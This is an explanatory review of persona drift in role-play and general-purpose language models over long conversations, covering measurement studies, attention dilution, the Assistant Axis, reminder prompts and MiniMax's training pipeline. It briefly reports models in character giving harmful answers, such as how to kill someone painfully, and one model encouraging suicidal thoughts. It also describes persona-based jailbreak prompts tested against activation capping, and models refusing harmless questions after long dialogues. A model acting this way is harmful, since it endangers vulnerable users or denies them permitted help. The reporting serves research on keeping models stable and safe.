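# Persona drift in dedicated role-play models and general-purpose models over long conversations

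## Role-play models, general-purpose models and the ways a persona can drift

A large language model is a program that continues text, and it can play a character in a conversation as readily as it can answer a question. People use these models as fictional companions, characters in games and interactive stories, and historical figures for students to interview. A persona is the character that a user or developer asks the model to play, including its voice, knowledge, motives and limits. Over a long conversation, what the model says or does often moves further and further from the assigned persona, which researchers call persona drift.

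A general-purpose model is an all-round assistant that plays a persona only because it is prompted to. A dedicated role-play model has been trained further on character dialogue in order to play personas. Companies that make companion apps and games have to choose between the two, and it is not obvious which stays in character longer.

### Two ways to give a model a persona

Even an ordinary assistant is a kind of character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes how it comes about. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing, which lets it imitate many sorts of speaker. Its developers then train it to play mainly one, a helpful and harmless AI assistant. Much of this stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model writes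 its own replies, people or programs score them, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

A developer who wants a different character can describe it in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation, or apply SFT and RL again, this time on character dialogue. The base model is the model this further training starts from, whether or not it was already a finished assistant.

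A formula from Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, shows where the two methods act. The reply at round $t$ is

$$r_t = f_\theta(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where $p$ is the system prompt, $h_{t-1}$ is everything both sides have said so far, $u_t$ is the user's new message and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Prompting sets $p$. Training changes $\theta$. As the conversation goes on, $p$ stays the same length while $h$ keeps growing.

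All of that text has to fit into the context window, the most a model can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2023, researchers working with a window of 2,048 tokens had to cut off the start of longer conversations. The limit matters less now. Luz de Araujo and colleagues ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds on seven models. The longest dialogue for each model was between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and the smallest window held 131,000, so the system prompt was still in the window when a persona faded.

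In *A Heterogeneous Temporal Memory Governance Framework for Long-Term LLM Persona Consistency*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that each method has its own weakness. A persona in the weights does not carry over when the developer changes the underlying model, and a persona in a prompt tends to weaken as the dialogue lengthens. In practice the two methods overlap, because most dedicated role-play models also read a character description in their prompt and have been trained to follow such descriptions.

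### From trained characters to companion products

Research on chatbots with a fixed persona is older than today's assistants. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen et al., 2025), a survey of long conversations with language models, traces it through PersonaChat, a 2018 dataset of dialogues with short character profiles. Developers mostly trained the early persona chatbots from scratch, and the chatbots had trouble sticking to a profile. Once large models could impersonate people on request, researchers asked whether a prompt was enough to maintain a persona.

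Two projects from 2023 found that it was not. *RoleLLM* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023) built profiles of 100 characters and compared a prompted GPT-4 with RoleLLaMA, a small open model fine-tuned for the project on role-play examples. The paper scored answers by word overlap with reference answers. The prompted GPT-4 did better than RoleLLaMA on speaking style (57.6 to 32.9) but worse on knowledge specific to the role (32.3 to 38.1). GPT-4 had written the reference answers for style, so the style gap probably overstates its advantage.

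Shao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Character-LLM*, went further and trained a separate model for each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort. For each character, they had a language model expand a biography into some 1,400 to 2,200 scenes, then fine-tuned a small model on them. They also included a few "protective" scenes in which someone asks the character about things it could not know. These were meant to prevent what they called character hallucination, such as an ancient Roman writing Python when asked. The term now covers any reply that invents facts about the character, the story or the user, or that uses knowledge the character could not have.

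Some of the reasons Wang and colleagues gave for training, such as the price of access to GPT-4 and the space character descriptions took up in a small context window, are now dated. The companies that now build role-play models give different reasons, based on watching users. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has spent three years tuning models for its companion apps Talkie and Xingye. Its *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* reports that when the company replaced the model behind an existing character, even with a better one, users often felt that the character's voice had been violated and switched back. MiniMax also disputes that strong general reasoning is enough for role-play. In its tests, other companies' models gave one character's lines to another when a user asked for several characters at once, or let two people go on chatting after they had said goodbye and walked apart. *The MiniMax-M2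 Series* (2026), which covers the company's wider model family, accordingly treats role-play as a separate track with its own data, benchmark and reward signal.

In its *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026), the video company Kuaishou acknowledges that general models can manage basic role-play from a prompt, and lists four things a dedicated model for games should add: good results without careful prompt-writing, stable output over many turns, built-in knowledge of the game's world, and a size small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Only the second is directly about long conversations. A studio could reasonably choose such a model for its cost alone.

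### The parts of a persona

"Staying in character" covers several things that can fail separately. Suppose a developer writes a character sheet for Silas Marrow, a doctor on a whaling ship in 1851.

| Part of the persona | What it covers | In Marrow's sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Word choice, rhythm, tone | Short, gruff sentences and no comforting |
| Facts | Biography, relationships, events so far | Lost two fingers to frostbite at Archangel |
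| Motives and behaviour | What the character wants and therefore does | Saves the laudanum for surgery, whoever begs |
| Boundaries | What the character cannot know or will not do | Knows no medicine after 1851; never speaks as an AI |
| Protocol compliance | Required formats, tags, tool calls, use of supplied evidence | Opens every reply with the ship's bells |

In round 1 the user, playing a sailor, shows Marrow a gashed palm. The model replies, "Four bells. Hold it still. I've sewn worse than that with eight fingers."

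Suppose two different models continue from there, and at round 40 the sailor asks for something for the pain. The first model answers, "Six bells. No. I've ten good fingers and not one of them is reaching for that bottle." This reply keeps the voice, the motive and the bells, but gets a fact wrong, since the character has lost two fingers. The second model answers, "I'm so sorry you're hurting. I lost two fingers at Archangel, so I do understand, but I need to keep the laudanum for surgery." This reply keeps the facts and the motive, but loses the voice and the bells.

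By round 90, when the sailor asks how many bottles are left, neither Marrow counts them. The first cries, "Bottles! You ask me for bottles, while the black sea howls for the souls I could not save!" The second explains that opioids can be addictive and lists safer ways to manage pain.

A single "consistency" score would hide most of this, and researchers have divided consistency into separate measures. Luz de Araujo and colleagues rate knowledge, style and in-character consistency, which means that the model makes no out-of-character remarks such as calling itself a language model. *AdaMARP* (2026), a framework for role-play with several characters, adds the stability of motives and values. In *RMTBench*, Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2025) distinguish understanding a character from staying in character when, for instance, a user asks which company developed the model. According to *Do LLMs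 Understand Personality?* (2026), most evaluation frameworks concentrate on facts, although a model can recall a profile accurately and still not behave like the person it describes.

Zhao and colleagues count protocol compliance as part of long-term persona consistency, alongside facts, timing, style and boundaries, because applications depend on it. A game needs tags to tell Marrow's actions from his speech and display them correctly, and an application that looks up old events for him needs the model to use them. Protocol compliance is less obviously part of a persona than the other four, since a reader might not notice a missing tag and one could argue that tags aren't part of who Marrow is. How well role-play models score depends heavily on whether it is included.

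### Two directions of drift

The second Marrow shows reversion to default, in which the persona fades and the ordinary assistant voice returns. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises a common explanation, that the system prompt has less and less influence relative to the growing conversation. The first Marrow shows theatrical drift, in which the performance becomes exaggerated and crowds out facts, tasks or instructions. Theatrical drift is harder to detect because the replies may seem more in character than ever.

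There is some evidence from inside the models that these really are opposite directions. Lu and colleagues recorded the internal activity of three general-purpose models as they played up to 275 roles. The main line of variation ran from assistant-like roles, such as consultant and reviewer, to figures such as ghosts and bards. The researchers then altered the activity artificially while the models played sober parts like researcher or lawyer. A small push away from the assistant end made the models inhabit their roles more fully, and a larger push often produced a mystical or theatrical way of speaking. This shows that a theatrical region exists at the far end of the line. It does not show that role-play training moves a model there, because none of the three was a dedicated role-play model. (Lu and colleagues also use "persona drift" for movement away from the assistant. A model that abandons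 Marrow for its default voice has drifted in the role-play sense and come home in theirs.)

General-purpose models can drift towards theatricality as well as blandness. *PersonaArena* (2026), a simulated social world for testing role-play, includes transcripts in which GPT-5.1 plays a thoughtful supermarket owner choosing tyres. Within five rounds he is lining up his keys, tapping the warranty sheet and squaring his papers into a stack, gestures that the evaluators found overly performative. A much smaller model has the same man speak of the waiting room's "calibrated rhythm". Both models did better with an emotional songwriter, whose part gives more room for display. The tyre scene was so short that "drift" may be the wrong word. Some theatricality is there almost from the start, and only a comparison of early and late replies can show whether it grows.

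### Change that the story has earned

Characters in stories change, so departing from the opening description is not always a fault. If a sailor dies in agony at round 60 because Marrow withheld the laudanum, a gentler Marrow at round 90 is good writing, but the same change would be drift if nothing in the story explained it.

Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) turned this into a test in *ArcANE*. They extracted 570 character arcs from 19 novels, each following one person along one psychological dimension, and then posed the same situation at different stages of the arc. In one example, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. Harry should refuse at the early stage, hesitate at a later one and agree at the last, so a model that gives the same answer each time is consistent but wrong. All six models they tested scored best when given the arc up to the relevant chapter, which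 beat the best alternative, such as chapter summaries or retrieved passages, by 2.2 to 8.4 points.

An improvised conversation, unlike a novel, has no reference for how a character should change, so the evaluator has to judge whether earlier events justify the new behaviour. MiniMax's benchmark takes this approach, allowing what the company calls "motivated character evolution" and penalising abrupt, unearned twists. A test that only compares each reply with the original character sheet will count some growth as drift and reward a model that cannot develop a character.

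### Measuring how long a persona lasts

Conversation lengths are hard to compare across studies. A turn is one message and a round is a user message plus the model's reply, but usage varies, and Li and colleagues count a query and its response as one turn. The dialogues in *Persistent Personas?* run for more than 100 rounds, so they contain over 200 messages. RMTBench has about 20 rounds per dialogue. In MiniMax's 100-turn test, the character speaks 50 times if a turn is one message and 100 times if it is a round. Dialogues with the same number of rounds can also differ in the amount of text, because some models write much longer replies.

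The tests also differ in who plays the user. Xiang and colleagues gave every model the same user messages, prepared in advance. MiniMax uses self-play, in which a model writes both the character's and the user's lines. That makes 100 turns practical, but a model that becomes repetitive or melodramatic may then write the user's lines that way too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues object that conversations between two models mix up the effects of length with the effects of models talking to each other. MiniMax checked for this by having one fixed model play the user in every test, and says the results were statistically similar.

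Few people want to read hundreds of such conversations, so most studies use a model judge, a language model that scores other models' replies. Some judges score more harshly than others. *PersonaArena* gave six judges the same small set of transcripts, and one model's average score ranged from 3.29 with GPT-4o to 4.50 with DeepSeek-R1. The ranking of the models changed much less, which suggests that comparing models under one judge is safer than comparing scores from different studies. According to Li and colleagues, judges also tend to favour models related to themselves.

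An experiment could test which model keeps its persona longer by giving two models the same character sheet and the same user, setting a minimum acceptable standard for one part of the persona, and counting the rounds each model stays above it. To isolate the effect of role-play training, the two models should also share a base model; otherwise a difference in size or age could explain the result. The experiment should also report each model's starting level, because a model that starts very well and declines may still be better at round 100 than one that was mediocre throughout.

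The answer may depend on the setting as well as the part chosen. A free-flowing story makes few demands on format, but a system with an external memory (a store outside the model from which past dialogue and facts return to the prompt) requires the model to use that material in a prescribed way. Two results for MiniMax's role-play model, MiniMax-M2-her, can therefore both be correct. It comes first overall in its maker's 100-turn benchmark, but in the external-memory test by Zhao and colleagues it repeatedly left out required tags and got the lowest score for how reasonably it handled the evidence.

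## How general-purpose models slip back to their default voice

A dedicated role-play model is worth training only if it keeps a character longer than a general-purpose model with a good prompt. In December 2025, Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured how well prompted models keep a character, using much longer conversations than earlier persona tests had. All seven of their models were general-purpose assistants, so the results show how a prompted persona fades but not whether role-play training would have prevented it.

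### Eight characters over a hundred rounds

The seven models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, ranging from 4 to 49 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose size is not public. Each played eight fictional characters, including Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast*, the vampire Lestat, Michael Scott from *The Office* and the computer HAL 9000. The system prompt contained a paragraph about the character and an instruction to stay in the role even if someone asked whether the model was an AI. Each model also had the same conversations without a persona, as a baseline.

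The researchers used two kinds of conversation, each with 102 user messages. Persona-directed dialogues were interviews, with questions like "Where did you grow up?" Goal-oriented dialogues used requests real people had typed to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. Every model received the same messages, and the researchers ran each dialogue twice with the messages in a different order, for a total of 36 long dialogues per model.

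A judge rated the replies as the dialogues went along, but those ratings alone can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the question, because the user asks something different at round 5 and round 95. The researchers therefore also asked one fixed set of test questions at every stage. They cut each finished dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full conversation, and placed the part before the cut (the prefix) in front of every test question. The score after $t$ rounds is

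$$M_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s\big(f_\theta(p, h_t, x_i)\big)$$

where $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the questions in the test set and $s$ scores the reply to each. To test Lestat halfway through, for example, the model reads his description, the first 50 or so rounds and then a test question. Its answer counts towards the average but never enters the conversation, so one question can't influence the next. The model, the persona and the questions stay the same from one cut to the next, so any change in $M_t$ has to come from the history $h_t$.

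The test sets covered personality (44 interview questions about the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness), each character's life and expertise, general instructions, instructions with checkable constraints, and safety.

In the goal-oriented dialogues, ratings of the character's knowledge, style and in-character consistency were significantly below their starting level by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, they fell significantly only in the last rounds. This difference remained when the researchers compared dialogues with equal amounts of text, so even if task replies were longer and filled up the context sooner, that would not fully explain it.

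Answers to test questions about the character's life and expertise got worse at about the same rate in interviews and task dialogues, and were already significantly worse at the first point tested after the start. Personality scores moved away from the character's known profile and towards those of the same model with no persona. The shift towards the no-persona scores was stronger after task dialogues.

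The wording of the replies changed in the same direction. The researchers used a program that finds word patterns that distinguish one set of texts from another. At the start, "Magnificent" and the pair "Gaston" and "fights" marked Gemini's replies as Gaston, while "As an AI" marked its ordinary replies. As the dialogues went on, the persona patterns became rarer and the ordinary ones more common. When run again on replies given after the full dialogue, the program found 41.27% fewer distinguishing patterns (95% confidence interval 36.50 to 45.73%). The replies had therefore become much harder to distinguish from those of a plain assistant, which is good evidence for reversion to default rather than random wandering, though the figure does not mean that a character had lost 41% of its voice.

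Reversion can look like progress on other tests. Models playing a persona started out worse at following general instructions than the same models without one, but caught up over the interviews as the character faded. They also started out more likely to answer harmful questions. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first gave an enthusiastic answer to a question about how to kill someone painfully, but after 102 rounds it refused in the assistant's usual words. A developer who tracked only the safety score would see an improvement, but after long interviews the models also refused harmless questions more often, including one about staging a massacre for a television show.

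A model judge scored everything except the checkable constraints. To test the judge, one of the researchers rated 250 items by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.96 for refusals and 0.44 for questions about the character, but only 0.12 for general instructions, where both answers were often acceptable. The finding on general instructions is therefore the weakest. The fixed user messages are also a limitation, since a real user would probably notice that Gaston had started to sound like a travel agent and might complain.

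### The shrinking share of the system prompt

The usual explanation for reversion starts from the way a language model reads its context. To produce each new token, the model draws on all the earlier tokens in proportions called attention weights, which add up to 1. It does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. The system prompt's share of the attention in one head is

$$\pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{|p|} \alpha_{t,i}$$

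where $t$ now counts tokens, $|p|$ is the length of the system prompt and $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the weight on token $i$. If a head spread its attention evenly, the share would be $|p|/t$. A character sheet of 500 tokens would get half the attention when the context held 1,000 tokens and 0.5% when it held 100,000. By then it would have very little influence on the next word.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) carried out the first careful test of this idea in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different system prompts. At each round, they replaced the latest user message with a probe question and used a program to check whether the answer still followed the system prompt, for instance whether a chatbot told to always reply in French still did. Over 200 conversations, compliance fell markedly within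 eight rounds, and the chatbots gradually began to follow each other's instructions. Those models are now several generations old, so this result doesn't show how many rounds a current model would keep following its system prompt.

The researchers then tracked $\pi(t)$ in a smaller Llama 2 model. In the attention head they illustrate, the share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, instead of following the smooth curve that even attention would give. Their explanation, which they prove only for a simplified model, is that the model's own words stay within a narrow region of its internal space set by the prompt, while the user's words add new directions. If that is right, the user's text weakens the prompt more than the model's own text does, and the speed at which a persona fades can't be predicted from the number of tokens alone.

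These results showed only that attention and compliance fall together. To test for a causal link, Li and colleagues raised the prompt's share of attention by replacing $\pi$ with $\pi^k$, for some $k$ between 0 and 1, and scaling down the attention to everything else. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The chatbots then followed their prompts for longer, which supports a causal link, but strong settings lowered their scores on a general knowledge test. Repeating the system prompt before user messages worked about as well, and better in the later rounds, but used up space in the context window.

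*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a causal experiment that also points to diluted attention, and derives the $1/t$ decline for when attention is spread evenly. It cautions that the prompt can receive a large share of attention even when the instruction has been lost, because some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a lot of weight while carrying almost nothing specific to the prompt. A better test is whether a trace of the prompt is still readable in the model's internal state.

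### What the rest of the conversation adds

In February 2026, a software fault cut the system prompt's share to zero. When the user of Paul, an always-on personal agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, greeted it, the agent replied as though Paul were somebody else. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) traces the problem to the software around the model, which sent Paul's persona with only the first message of a session. The conversation history remained, so the model could still read what it had said as Paul.

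Fraile Navarro recreated the fault in controlled sessions. Each had 1 to 15 automated check-ins, in which the software prompted the agent to look for anything that needed doing, followed by a message from a human. The fault appeared in none of the 20 sessions that kept the persona in the system prompt on every turn, but in 37 of the 40 that included it only on the first turn. The agent treated Paul as a third party, denied that it could talk to the user, or answered with the code word meant for the check-ins. Sessions with 15 check-ins fared no worse than those with one. Putting the persona back in the system prompt restored it in all 10 sessions tested.

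The missing prompt alone was not enough to cause the break. Even without it, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else when the session had opened with a persona-rich conversation between a human and Paul instead of an automated check-in. The conversation history had maintained the persona. Fraile Navarro notes that the two openings differed in both content and speaker, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

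This fits the difference between interviews and task dialogues in the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. A model's own earlier replies are part of the text it continues. After fifty interview questions, the history contains fifty examples of Gaston in character, whereas fifty requests for recipes and travel plans increasingly fill it with answers any assistant would give, each making the next more likely. On this reading, the prompt's influence shrinks while the history either makes up for the loss or adds to it. No one has yet tested the combination directly. The study of Paul is not evidence against the attention account, because it is limited to one model and short sessions, and fifteen brief check-ins would hardly dilute a system prompt.

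Drift is hard to measure by tone because a persona can apparently be gone before the conversation shows any sign of it. Agents without the persona prompt chatted normally when the human's message did not use Paul's name, but all 10 gave the name Claude when asked directly who they were.

### The Assistant Axis

The shrinking prompt explains why a persona fades, but not why the assistant voice replaces it. Lu and colleagues offer a possible answer in their January 2026 work on the Assistant Axis, a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how assistant-like the model is at a given moment.

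They located it by having each of three models play the 275 roles. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. A model judge removed the replies that were not really in role. While a model writes, each layer of the network holds a long list of numbers for each token. The researchers averaged these numbers at a middle layer over the remaining replies, representing each role as a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They did the same for the model answering as itself.

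A standard technique, principal component analysis, then found the direction along which the points differed most. The plain assistant sat almost at one end of it, within 3% of the edge of the range, and on the other main directions it was somewhere in the middle. The axis itself is a simple difference of averages,

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

where $\bar{h}_{\text{assistant}}$ is the average activity of the model as itself and $\bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$ is the average over the fully played roles. Projecting the model's current activity onto $v$ gives a single number, which is high when the model is close to its assistant self.

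The direction seems to exist before assistant training. When the researchers compared Gemma 2 with its version from before that training, the main directions were nearly identical. Pushing models without assistant training towards the assistant end made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants. Assistant training therefore appears to settle the model at one end of an existing direction. A persona prompt moves the model away from that end, and the model would then return to it as the default when the prompt weakens. This return is an inference, because Lu and colleagues gave the models no character to play in their test of long conversations and so did not observe a fading persona moving back towards the assistant end.

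That test covered four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long, and another model playing the user. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the latest user message predicted a reply's position on the axis quite well, accounting for 53 to 77% of the variation, but it accounted for only 10% of the variation in how far the reply had moved since the previous one. The models were responding to what the user had just asked more than drifting steadily in one direction.

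Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept models at the assistant end. Messages that moved them away included emotional confessions, demands that the model reflect on its own nature, and requests to write in a specific voice. This is a plausible second reason why task dialogues weaken a persona. If the sailor asks Silas Marrow for a checklist for treating burns, the request would tend to move the model towards the assistant end, however long the conversation has been, while a confession that he is afraid to die at sea would tend to move it away.

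Lu and colleagues, who use "drift" in the opposite sense, set out to keep models close to the assistant. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved so far from the assistant that it ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts. Their remedy, activation capping, sets a floor under the model's position on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

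Here $h$ is the activity at one layer, $\langle h, v \rangle$ is its position on the axis and $\tau$ is the floor. If the position is above $\tau$, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If $v$ has length 1, $\tau$ is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, and the formula adds three units of $v$ to bring the position back to 5. The researchers applied this at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. They set the floor at the 25th percentile of the positions recorded while the models answered as themselves or played roles.

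The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that try to extract harmful answers by assigning the model a character who would give them. The rate of harmful replies fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of these tests checked whether the model could still play a harmless character well. Because capping sets a minimum designed to keep the model near its assistant self, it would tend to pull Marrow back towards the consultant. Setting a maximum instead could in principle hold a model away from its default voice, but it risks producing the theatrical style that appears when models go too far in that direction.

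Models can also leave the assistant persona during ordinary work. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) interrupted copies of a real 1,242-turn coding session at several points with unrelated questions, such as which programming language the model liked best. A fresh assistant tends to answer that it has no preferences, but after the coding session one model replied that it preferred Python. Of 23 models, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower for assistant-like manner, on a scale from 0 to 3, after the coding session than after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drop often appeared by the earliest point measured, and it did not grow steadily.

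This only appears to contradict the finding that coding keeps models near the assistant persona, because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues recorded internal activity during short coding conversations, while Ding and colleagues judged answers to personal questions after very long ones. The comparison with filler text matters more here. Both versions had the same length, so the difference must come from their content, which is another reason to doubt that length alone explains drift in either direction.

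### Do larger models drift more?

Larger models kept their characters better in the experiment by Luz de Araujo and colleagues. The researchers sorted the models into three size classes: the smaller model in each family, the larger one, and Gemini. Between the start and end of the dialogue, scores on questions about the character fell about 18 points less with each step up in size (95% confidence interval 13 to 23). Ratings of the dialogues and personality scores also held up better in the larger models. All three classes still declined, and even Gemini's loss was significant. Gemini is the only model in the top class and its size is unknown, so some of the apparent effect of scale could be due to Google's training methods.

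Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) had reached the opposite conclusion in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*. They had pairs of identical models discuss 36 personal themes, taken from a psychological study of how strangers become close. After 12, 24 and 36 themes, the models filled in 14 questionnaires on personality, relationships, motivation and emotion. In the Llama 3.1 family, the 8-billion-parameter model showed no significant change on 23 of 40 traits, compared with 6 for the 70-billion model and 7 for the 405-billion model. The larger model also had fewer stable traits than the smaller one in the Mixtral family (19 against 27) and the Qwen 2 family (16 against 20).

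Most of the disagreement comes from study design. The models in that comparison had no persona. The small ones often declined to discuss friendship or regret, saying they were AIs, and then explained the concept in general terms. The large ones invented a life story and kept building on it. A model that keeps calling itself an AI counts as perfectly stable when it has no character to maintain, but the same answers would count as a complete failure if it were supposed to be playing Lestat.

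The self-play design also makes the effect harder to interpret. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that models debating copies of themselves each settle into their own style, and that different models paired together influence each other's styles, some much more strongly than others. Changes in a questionnaire score over 36 themes may therefore reflect this mutual influence as much as one model's instability. The newer experiment avoids this problem by using fixed user messages.

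Choi and colleagues ran a second experiment with personas, but only on GPT-4o and the largest Llama, so the results can't be compared by model size. The Llama model was stable on 7 traits without a persona and on 10 or 16 with one, depending on the type of character. GPT-4o was stable on 5 without a persona and on 2 or 6 with one. The newer result is the relevant one for a developer who wants a prompted character to last, and it favours the larger model. The older study is still a useful warning about characters with thin descriptions, because a capable model will fill the gaps with invented details and then have to stay consistent with them.

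### Reminder prompts

Capping and adjusted attention both require access to a model's internal workings, which users of commercial models don't have. The simplest remedy is to tell the model again which persona it should play. *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, published in September 2026, compares several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations with four models: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B.

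The persona was a student with moderate or marked symptoms of ADHD, chatting with a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them the student's. After every four turns, four model judges rated the latest exchange on 18 symptoms, for a total score between 0 and 54. In some conversations, the software did not intervene. In others, it inserted a message that only the model playing the student could see, and removed it after the next reply. The message was either the complete persona description or a two-sentence reminder to follow the persona in the system prompt. The software inserted it either on a fixed schedule, three times per conversation, or whenever the score had moved more than about 4.3 points from its first value.

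A fifth method used another model as a monitor. Whenever the score had moved too far, the monitor compared the student's recent behaviour with the first ratings, item by item, and wrote a short instruction to fit the situation. For Marrow, the equivalent might be "You have comforted the sailor twice. Be curt, and do not offer him the laudanum."

| Help given | Average score, first check | Average score, last check | Reduction in rate of decline |
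|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | n/a |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona, when drift appears | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Short reminder, when drift appears | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific instruction, when drift appears | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The reductions refer to the part of the conversation after the second check, when help could first have an effect. Much of the loss had already happened by then, so the student was still left almost 8 points below the starting score even though the specific instruction cut the rate of decline by 87%.

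Waiting for signs of drift before intervening worked no better overall than intervening on a fixed schedule. It also took more interventions, because the score crossed the threshold so often that the typical conversation received four full descriptions or five short reminders instead of three. Sending the full persona worked modestly better than sending a short reminder. Short reminders did not significantly help the student with moderate symptoms, perhaps because a vague instruction to stay in character offers little guidance when the character is subtle.

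On the fixed schedule, the benefit also wore off quickly. When a reminder came between two checks, the average score hardly changed (down 0.55 points with the short version, up 0.82 with the full persona), but without one it fell by about 5 points. Part of that difference reflects the steep early decline, before any reminders began. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a reminder works by putting the persona close to the next reply and stops working when the software removes it. Separate runs with five scheduled reminders instead of three did only slightly better.

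The 87% figure needs some caution. The monitor saw the same 18 items that the judges used for the final score, so its instructions may have improved the score more than the portrayal. It also had information that the other methods lacked, and the experiment did not test specific instructions given on a fixed schedule. All the methods were designed to keep the student close to the first ratings, whether or not those ratings reflected a faithful portrayal. Some of the decline may not be drift, because a student who has already described losing her homework has less reason to mention it again, and a judge who sees only the latest four turns will then record fewer symptoms.

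Even so, without help the score dropped by more than two thirds within 14 replies, in much newer models than the ones Li and colleagues tested. For a developer with a prompted character, sending the full description again every few rounds is an easy first step, since it only adds tokens. A monitor is worth its additional cost if someone can specify which behaviours matter and check them reliably. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest instead retrieving only the parts of the history relevant to the current message, which would also reduce the amount of text competing with the persona.

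## How role-play models are trained for long conversations

Companies that train dedicated role-play models try to adjust a model's weights so that it stays in character over many rounds by default, whereas reminders and monitors have to run throughout the conversation. MiniMax has described how it trained MiniMax-M2-her, which it introduced in January 2026, and Kuaishou published its training method for the KuaiRP models in September. Both companies train on artificial dialogues and then apply RL, but they reward very different things.

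The artificial dialogues come from other language models, which tend to have the faults that the training is meant to remove. MiniMax found that most models deteriorate after about turn 20. The writing gets worse, the plot loses momentum and the replies grow longer, which creates more chances for contradictions. Small flaws also multiply as the model continues from its own earlier replies. A company that trained on long, unedited dialogues would risk teaching its model these faults.

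### How MiniMax writes and repairs its dialogues

MiniMax starts from a library of more than a million descriptions of characters and users. For each dialogue, the software draws a character, a user and two "expert" models, each of which MiniMax has fine-tuned on writing in a particular style. One expert plays the character and the other plays the user, so a terse character may meet a long-winded, literary user. The dialogue then grows in a loop:

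1. A planning module adds instructions to the context that steer the direction and mood of the conversation.
2. The two experts write several candidates for the next turns.
3. A reward model (a model trained to score text) rates the candidates on several qualities, and the software keeps the best. This is called best-of-N sampling, where N is the number of candidates.
4. At regular intervals, a model judge reviews the latest segment and rewrites whatever has gone wrong. The corrected segment joins the history, and the loop continues from there.

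Best-of-N sampling removes many bad turns but is not enough for a long dialogue. If it lets a contradiction through in only 1% of turns, the chance that a 100-turn dialogue contains at least one is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. Later turns then build on the contradiction. For example, if one of the experts gives Silas Marrow ten fingers at turn 12, later turns may have him play the fiddle.

The periodic rewriting, which MiniMax compares to a script doctor's work, is meant to stop errors from compounding in this way. The judge looks for physical contradictions, confusion between characters, sentences that largely repeat the previous few, and surface errors such as mixed languages and misused quotation marks. It would change Marrow's finger count back to eight before the next segment begins.

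A dialogue can stagnate even if it contains no errors. According to MiniMax, even the best models let long stories settle into uneventful daily life or circle around one topic. A second planner, on the user's side, therefore judges whether the conversation is progressing, slightly stagnant or repetitive. If the story needs a new development, the planner picks an event or a flashback from material prepared for the character and gives the model playing the user a loose direction. For instance, when the sailor has begged for laudanum for the tenth time, he might report that the bottle is missing.

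This produces livelier data, but the story then depends heavily on the simulated user to move it forward, and real users may not do so. MiniMax partly addresses this by adding plot stages and "stagnation breakers" to thin character descriptions, so that the character can also move the story forward.

At one point the company's prompts contained so many domineering chief executives that the model risked becoming aggressive in general, so the software now samples evenly across identities, attitudes, events, personalities and relationships. It also sometimes lets one side speak several times in a row, since people don't always take turns in real conversations.

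### What M2-her learns from annotators

Training on these dialogues gives the model a baseline. The RL stage then uses feedback from a large team of annotators who talk to the model in MiniMax's products, as ordinary users would. The software records explicit signals, such as likes, dislikes and requests to regenerate a reply, and implicit ones, such as session length.

MiniMax processes these signals before using them, because it found that raw feedback pushed models towards clickbait or bland, average replies. It first groups the annotators by how active they are, how they interact and when they work, so that one group's habits aren't mistaken for differences in quality. It then estimates which signals reflect satisfaction. Session duration predicted satisfaction well, while the number of turns was a weaker and noisier predictor. Finally, it discards feedback on replies below a minimum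 standard, since people will play along with a reply that is broken but funny.

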